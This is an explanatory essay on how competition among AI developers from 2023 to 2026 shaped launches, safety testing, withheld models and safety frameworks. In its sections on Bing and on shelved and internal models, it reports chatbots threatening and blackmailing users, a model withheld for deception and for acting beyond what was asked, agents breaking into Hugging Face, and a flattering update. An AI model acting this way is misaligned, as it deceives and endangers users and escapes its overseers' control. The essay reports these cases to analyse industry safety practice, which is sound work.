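On Monday 6 February 2023, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. The next day Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, launched a version of its search engine Bing that included a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman* describes the launch event, where Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said, "A race starts today." He wanted Google to respond, and told The Verge, "I want people to know that we made them dance," according to Fortune (2023).

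Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value on February 8, 2023, after Reuters pointed out an error in a promotional video for Google's chatbot Bard. In the video, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with taking the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9%, while Microsoft's rose by about 3%.

The mistake hurt nobody. Coulter and Bensinger, in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, attributed the fall in Alphabet's shares to both the error and a disappointing presentation, which fed worries that Google was losing ground to Microsoft. Gil Luria, an analyst, said Google had "fallen asleep" on putting AI into search and made the mistake because it then rushed to catch up. If he was right, investors were punishing Google for being behind, and the error was a sign of that.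 Microsoft's demonstration also contained factual errors, but they came to light later, so the two companies' share prices can't be compared cleanly. Alphabet's shares had recovered by May.

Bing behaved worse. Within about a week of its launch, it told Marvin von Hagen, a German student who had published its hidden instructions, that he was a potential threat to its "integrity and confidentiality". It told Lazar "I can blackmail you" and then deleted the message, according to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter*. It also told Roose that it loved him.

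Microsoft responded quickly with a post in its *The new Bing & Edge* series, explaining that the chatbot could go astray in conversations of 15 or more questions and that users had given 71% of its answers a thumbs up. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft announced in another post in the series a cap of five exchanges per conversation and 50 per day.

Some users then objected to the safeguard on social media, after which Microsoft raised the caps to six and 60 and promised further increases, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. A month after the launch, Bing passed 100 million daily users for the first time, and a third of them were new to it, according to Engadget's *Microsoft says Bing has crossed 100 million daily active users*.

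A harmless mistake therefore hurt Google far more, and far sooner, than a chatbot's threats to real people hurt Microsoft. This was partly because Google had far more to lose. Nadella pointed out that Microsoft needed only a few more users, whereas Google had to keep all of its users and its profit margin. The same threats from Google's chatbot might have hurt Google badly.

Google responded to its embarrassment with more testing, giving Bard to a group of outsiders that week. Its employees were still unhappy. In February one of them wrote in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch," and nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed the note. Another tester found that Bard's advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that in March Gennai overruled members of her team who had concluded in a risk evaluation that Bard was not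 ready. She replied that she had added to their list of risks and passed it to a group of senior leaders, who made the decision. Google opened Bard to the public that month and called it an experiment.

### How long the early leads lasted

ChatGPT still has far more users than its rivals. In an American antitrust case against Google, evidence showed that the company estimated ChatGPT had about 600 million monthly users in March 2025, compared with 350 million for Gemini, formerly Bard. Microsoft, which had renamed its chatbot Copilot, said that July that its Copilot products together had more than 100 million. The last two columns of the table come from Zou's survey and Menlo Ventures' estimates.

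| Product | Launch | Monthly users in 2025 | Main assistant of American AI users, June 2026 | Maker's share of business spending on direct access to models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | 600 million | 58% | 31% |
| Copilot (first Bing) | February 2023 | 100 million | – | – |
| Gemini (first Bard) | March 2023 | 350 million | 25% | 9% |
| Claude | March 2023 | – | 7% | 55% |

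Among ordinary users, the company that launched first has kept a large lead for four years, but it is less clear whether that lead was big enough to force its rivals to race. Of the people in Zou's survey who mainly use either ChatGPT or Gemini, 70% mainly use ChatGPT. In the worked example based on Choi and colleagues' model, a first-mover share of 70% makes firms race only if each expects the other to. ChatGPT's share is 63% by user counts, at which both firms would wait, and more than 81% by Graphite's estimate of sessions, at which both would race. The thresholds come from invented numbers, but they show that the model's prediction can change with how the lead is measured.

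OpenAI's early lead among business customers did not last. Anthropic launched Claude more than three months after ChatGPT and now earns more than OpenAI from selling direct access to its models. Businesses can compare suppliers on their own tasks and send each task to a different model, so an early lead helps less unless the product stays ahead. Consumers have less reason to look for another chatbot once theirs is good enough.

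Microsoft's experience also counts against the idea that timing decides everything. Bing's chatbot reached the public about six weeks before Google's, and Microsoft (2023) reported half a billion chats in the first three months. But Bing remained a small search engine. By the end of the year Nadella was calling his challenge to Google "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023). In *Bing When You're Winning*, Siegler thinks Microsoft lost a chance to win consumer AI, and perhaps search.

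Testifying in the antitrust case, Nadella attributed Google's dominance of search to agreements that made it the default on phones and computers, as Fortune (2023) reported. Control of the default probably helped Gemini catch up too, since Google could add it to Android phones and its search engine. But this can't be the full explanation, because Microsoft could promote Copilot on most of the world's office computers and gained much less from it. ChatGPT had no such advantage and did better than both. It was free and easy to use, its name soon came to stand for the whole technology, and Bard was a weaker product for most of 2023.

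Google and Anthropic still did well after waiting. Alphabet's revenue passed $400 billion in 2025, and Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 was the largest in history. Pichai was largely right when he told his staff in February 2023 that some of Google's most successful products weren't first to market.

These figures don't prove that companies lose little by being careful, though. Google had the money, researchers and customers to recover from a late start. Anthropic may have gained from OpenAI's haste, because ChatGPT's success drew heavy investment into AI, some of which went to Anthropic. Both companies also launched within four months of ChatGPT, so their results are weak evidence about the effects of a two-year wait. A careful start-up that ran out of money in 2023 would not appear in the table. Executives also didn't have these figures when they were deciding. In December 2022,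 Google had to choose while its employees were asking whether it had missed its chance.

### Faults that came out after release

Some people defend the early launches on safety grounds. They argue that ordinary people use a chatbot in ways no tester would think of, so a company learns of the chatbot's faults only by releasing it. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that exchanges like his with Bing "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

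That fault had apparently turned up already. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) describes a complaint posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, more than two months before the launch. A user in India wrote that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had become rude and, when threatened with a report, had said that nobody would listen. Mollman could not confirm that the messages were real. But Microsoft acknowledged that Sydney was the codename of an earlier chat feature it had been testing in India since late 2020, and Bing called itself Sydney when it misbehaved. Testers could also have asked it 15 questions in a row without releasing it to the public.

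The defence is stronger for OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025. Some staff had sensed a problem beforehand, but the faults became obvious only after everyone had the update. In 2026, the faults in OpenAI's long-running model showed up when its own employees used it, which suggests that a company can often get the benefit of real use from a small group.

A public launch has two advantages over a private trial. Rivals can learn from it, as Google may have done when it limited the length of Bard conversations a month after Microsoft limited Bing's. It can also make governments aware of risks, and Perrigo credits ChatGPT with alerting regulators to dangers that Amodei had worried about for years. Both benefits go mainly to others, so they are probably not why a company launches.

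The strength of this argument depends on the fault. Microsoft could fix a rude chatbot in ten days by limiting the length of conversations. But if a released model helps someone break into a hospital's computers, withdrawing the model doesn't undo the attack, and a developer that has published the model's weights can't withdraw it at all.

### Less time for tests

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and said it then spent six months making the model safer before releasing it in March 2023. Microsoft had already put it into Bing by February, and later models had less time for safety work before release.

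The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed a new set of tests for catastrophic risks into one week before releasing GPT-4o that May. Staff had received invitations to the launch party before the tests began. One person said of the tests, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI agreed that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners, and a member of the team responsible said the week had been long enough to finish the tests.

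In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some people testing OpenAI's next model, o3, had less than a week to do it. A tester who had worked on GPT-4 had six months, and said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. People familiar with the process blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

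That reply is partly right. Computers can now run in an afternoon tests that took people weeks in 2022, and a model that differs little from the last one needs less new testing. But automated tests mostly check for dangers that somebody has already thought of. A week of testing would have missed the problem that took two months to find in GPT-4, unless someone had known to look for it. This is partly why the update that made GPT-4o flatter users got through testing later that month.

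All of this evidence comes from one company, mostly from anonymous sources. It fits the idea that companies test less as rivals catch up, since GPT-4 had few serious competitors and o3 had several. Faster release schedules could also explain the pattern, although competition is probably one reason the schedules got faster.

### What it cost OpenAI to hold a model back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model would also go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back.

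Early in the year, Anthropic gave up a military contract on principle. OpenAI later withheld a model it was about to sell to the public, when slightly more American businesses were paying Anthropic than OpenAI. Read strictly, the race models predict that OpenAI would have released the model despite the risk.

The decision may not have cost much, however. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna only the week before. Customers therefore had new models to buy. They missed out on a better agent, since people expected GPT-6.1 to improve most at working without human help. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited only weeks for an improvement.

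Nobody knows how many more businesses would have paid OpenAI in October if GPT-6.1 had been on sale. Losing a few weeks' growth would be hard to see in records such as Kharazian's, which suggests that the delay was not a disaster. Deciding whether to delay would have been much harder for a company whose last model was a year old.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. An agent that deceives its user and does things nobody asked for endangers whoever pays for it, and a bank that caught one doing so might cancel its contract. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, its agents had hacked Hugging Face that summer, and its leaders had backed calls for a slowdown two weeks earlier, so a scandal in October would have been unusually damaging. The case shows that a leading developer can skip a release during a close contest, but it is weaker evidence that one would do so to protect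 people who aren't its customers.

### Stronger models that stay inside

A company can keep using a model after shelving its release. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described a larger version of the same problem, drawing on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. According to these accounts, both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, and many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Some think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

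Employees also said they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed training one recent model to improve security.

Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, suggests that American companies may be realising that they can't please investors if their products are too dangerous to deploy. This is a strong commercial argument for safety research. A developer with a very powerful model that it considers too dangerous to sell could earn a great deal by learning to control it, even if its customers didn't care about harm to other people. The argument assumes that the company would rather withhold the model than sell it as it is. If a rival released a comparable model first, the company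 might change its mind, as Google did in December 2022.

A company can also profit from a model without releasing it. One option under discussion is to keep the strongest models internal and sell products built with their help. An unreleased version of Claude has already produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem. Such models can also speed up work on their successors, so a developer might hold back every release and still be racing. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, and the models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released.

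## Whether AI companies copy each other's safety measures

If AI companies are in a race to the top, then when one adopts a safety measure, its rivals should follow. Safety frameworks provide the longest record for testing this. A dozen companies have published one and several have revised theirs, so outsiders can see what later companies copied, what they left out and what the first companies have since withdrawn.

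### From one framework to twelve

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. It consisted largely of if-then promises. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. If it couldn't add them in time, it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (original policy, quoted in PC Gamer).

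OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In a review of its own policy, Anthropic (2026) counts both as successes and says they came "within a few months". OpenAI's framework came three months after Anthropic's policy, but Google DeepMind's came eight months after it, just before governments and AI companies met at a summit in Seoul.

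At that summit, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next one, in Paris in February 2025. The deadline seems to have mattered a lot. Meta published its framework the week before the Paris summit, 17 months after Anthropic's policy. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced a framework, more than half of them that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

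The 12 include Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, which hardly compete with Anthropic for staff or customers, so a promise to governments explains their frameworks better than rivalry does. Governments may even have hurried OpenAI, because Britain had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before it hosted the first summit in November 2023.

### What the copies left out

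The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains direct evidence of copying. OpenAI wrote in the footnotes that two kinds of internal report it had adopted, one on what a model can do and one on whether its safeguards are good enough, parallel Anthropic's. OpenAI also drew on Meta's framework when it decided which dangers to track, although Meta had adopted a framework later than OpenAI did.

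Most AI companies fall well short of copying each other's best safety practices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

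The results on how companies govern themselves show where the copying stopped:

| Feature of the framework | Companies (of 12) scoring at least 50% |
|---|---|
| Rules for deciding whether to go ahead with a model | 10 |
| Protected ways for staff to report breaches | 4 |
| A board committee that oversees AI risk | 2 |
| Internal audit | 1 (Microsoft) |
| A senior executive responsible for risk | 1 (Anthropic) |
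| A management committee on risk | 1 (G42) |
| An oversight body outside the board | 1 (Anthropic) |

A risk officer or an internal auditor costs very little compared with training a model, so expense can't explain why so few companies copied these features. But both give someone the standing to object to a launch. Ten companies wrote down how their leaders would decide, but few gave anyone else much power over the decision.

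The scores measure what companies put in their frameworks, not what they do. Google may well audit its AI work without saying so in its framework. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that their scoring involves judgement.

Companies copied the idea of a danger threshold but generally did not define it precisely. None scored above 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable". OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but a limit on risk would also need to state the highest acceptable probability of that harm.

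In its framework, OpenAI also promises that if a model reaches a "Critical" level, it will "halt further development" until it has worked out which safeguards would be enough. A model reaches one such level if it speeds up AI research so much that, for several months in a row, a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. But OpenAI added that it expected to revise the framework before any model became that capable, so the promise may never apply in its present form.

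### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying it may adjust its own requirements if "another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards" (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Its reason was that such a release could greatly increase the danger to the world and make OpenAI's safeguards less able to reduce it.

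Before using the clause, OpenAI must confirm that the rival has really done this and judge that weakening its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and, "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Suppose the yearly chance of an AI disaster is 1%, and a careless company's release raises it to 5%. If OpenAI then relaxes its safeguards and adds 0.2 percentage points, the increase is small relative to 5%, even though it is a fifth of the original 1%. If five companies reason the same way, together they add one percentage point, as much as the original risk. Stelling and colleagues similarly criticize several companies for measuring their risk against competitors, which they think could let standards weaken across the industry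 over time.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as banning the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating misuse.

### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic loosened its own policy in small steps before rewriting it. In its public record of every version, the company admits that one round of safety tests in 2024 finished three days after the three-month limit (Anthropic, 2026). It then extended the limit to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter security standard, it widened the group of insiders the standard did not have to stop.

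The rewrite of 24 February 2026 was much larger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to meet the second standard, which is more demanding, if other developers don't. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this had not yet happened.

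Anthropic gave further reasons in its review. Its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, and the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. More capable models might also need some security measures that no single company could provide, and the research organisation RAND considered the strictest security standard "currently not possible". Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

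The new policy contains promises that depend on what rivals do. They apply mainly to "highly capable" models, meaning models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, such a model, and no rival is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead |
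| Every rival with such a model has strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it can |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A careless rival is close behind or ahead | No promise to delay |

The second promise puts the idea of a race to the top in writing. It could help companies that would all be careful if they trusted one another. But the last row describes the situation in which competition puts the most pressure on safety, and Anthropic has not committed to a particular action there, though it clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

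Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders saw the rewrite as a broken promise, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that all the labs "succumb to the incentives". He thinks the companies created the race themselves by resisting laws that would have made their voluntary promises binding on everyone.

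Tegmark's criticism is hard to apply equally to all the companies, since Anthropic has supported some regulation. But the rewrite is evidence against the race to the top. Anthropic started the practice of making such promises, and two and a half years later it decided that it couldn't keep the most demanding one unless others did the same. Its claim that pausing alone might make the world less safe is also debatable, since in Gan's model one lab that nearly stopped achieved about a quarter of the benefit of a common limit.

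In exchange, Anthropic required itself to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in some circumstances, to let outsiders review it. It also publishes nonbinding safety goals. One was to build a system that finds ways around its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of people it rewards for doing so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, nearly three months early.

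### How far outside evaluators spread

Sam Altman endorsed Dario Amodei's call for pacing on 12 September 2026, two and a half hours after Amodei made it (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The same day, Altman matched Amodei's promise to admit outside evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that evening that the direction was right but the details needed work.

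*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published nine days later by the AI policy research centre GovAI, set out what a serious version would require. Evaluators would work inside the company continuously, publish a detailed report at least every three months, and have a clear way to escalate serious concerns. OpenAI's November pilot had narrower terms than Anthropic's October arrangement.

Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of what Altman promised. He also notes that OpenAI described it as fulfilling the White House accord, which the leading companies had signed in September, and did not mention Altman's promise. If that description is complete, OpenAI was keeping its commitment to the government rather than matching a competitor. Both motives probably played a part, since Altman made his promise before the accord existed.

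### What else could explain the copying

Amodei thinks AI companies copy each other's safety measures mainly because they compete for staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that asking recruits to tell other companies why they chose Anthropic gets those companies interested "almost without fail". He adds that customers and the media sometimes have the same effect, and that the effect is stronger when the company setting the example is in the lead. He may be right, but his account relies on conversations that nobody outside the companies can check.

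Staff can also push their own employer to act, even if no rival has acted first. In July 2026, two months before the chief executives called for a slower pace, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own, and asked the American government to help develop ways to control the pace. If employees at several companies want the same thing, their employers may adopt similar measures without copying each other. Hiring from one another could have a similar effect, because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and people still move between the companies.

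Laws can't explain the first frameworks, which came out years before the relevant laws took effect, but they now make it unlikely that any large developer will abandon its framework. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, with fines of up to $1 million for violations. New York's RAISE Act will require frameworks from January 2027. Illinois has passed a similar law and will add annual independent audits in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. In Europe, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which obliges them to give regulators a framework.

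Anthropic's example may have influenced legislators more than it influenced rivals. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic hoped from the start that its policy would influence the law, so this would be a success for the company, but it would not show that competition makes companies safer.

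A law that punishes a company for breaking its own promises could also lead it to promise less. Anthropic rewrote its policy less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and it now handles its legal duties in a separate document. The fines probably had little influence on the rewrite, since Anthropic doesn't cite them as a reason and $1 million is a tiny sum for such a company. But a larger fine could encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks unless the law also specified what they must contain.

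The companies were also trying to head off stricter laws. Berkowitz pointed out that the chief executives made their announcements 51 days before congressional elections, while legislators were demanding action on AI. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said their calls would otherwise look like an attempt to write rules in their own favour. By November, California was considering emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI labs, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A company gives up less by admitting monitors voluntarily if it expects the law to require them anyway.

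Better evidence could separate these causes. New York's law will apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers, a financial news site. If smaller developers that compete for the same researchers publish equally demanding frameworks, the law can't be the reason. Companies' hiring records would show whether those that lose the most recruits to Anthropic are the first to copy it. Internal messages would be more revealing, and court cases may make them public, as Google's antitrust trial did with its messages. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control of their systems.

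### Whether only cheap measures spread

Much of the record fits the cynical view that cheap, visible safety measures spread while companies avoid or withdraw costly ones. Twelve companies have published safety frameworks, but Anthropic has withdrawn its promise to pause. Pausing could have lost the company its place in the market. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that when researchers checked earlier voluntary commitments, companies had done best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models from theft. Customers and journalists can see a watermark, but good security is expensive and almost invisible to them.

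Risk officers and auditors don't fit the rule, however, because companies neglect them even though they cost little. Companies seem to avoid measures that could stop a launch. This would also explain why OpenAI accepted outside evaluators, who can criticise a decision but can't overrule it.

Some costly measures have spread too. Anthropic reports that other companies have added filters similar to the ones it uses to block help with biological weapons. These filters cost money to develop and run, and they can frustrate legitimate researchers. Rivalry may not be the main cause of their spread. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers found that their own tests could no longer rule out that their models could help people make such weapons, which gave each developer its own reason to add filters.

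The strongest evidence against the cynical rule is Anthropic's decision, only a few days old, to pause the general release of new advanced models until its safety and security measures catch up. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Amodei announced the pause on 30 November 2026. The company will also delay a planned training run by at least six weeks, according to *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), from the technology outlet InfoQ. After it trains each new frontier model, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

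These steps delayed Anthropic, and delay is what hurts a company most in a race, but it took them without waiting for its rivals. Concern about safety may not have been its only reason. Twelve days earlier, just before its share sale, more than 1,000 people had signed a public statement criticising the risks it was taking. OpenAI had already shelved a model in September, so Anthropic wasn't the first of the two to accept a delay.

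OpenAI responded within hours by proposing two safety principles for the whole industry. Principles are easy to copy, but if there is a race to the top, we would expect OpenAI or Google to also give up some weeks of training. It is too early to tell whether either will. Some users gave them little encouragement, including one who replied to Amodei's announcement that they hoped Google would crush both Anthropic and OpenAI.
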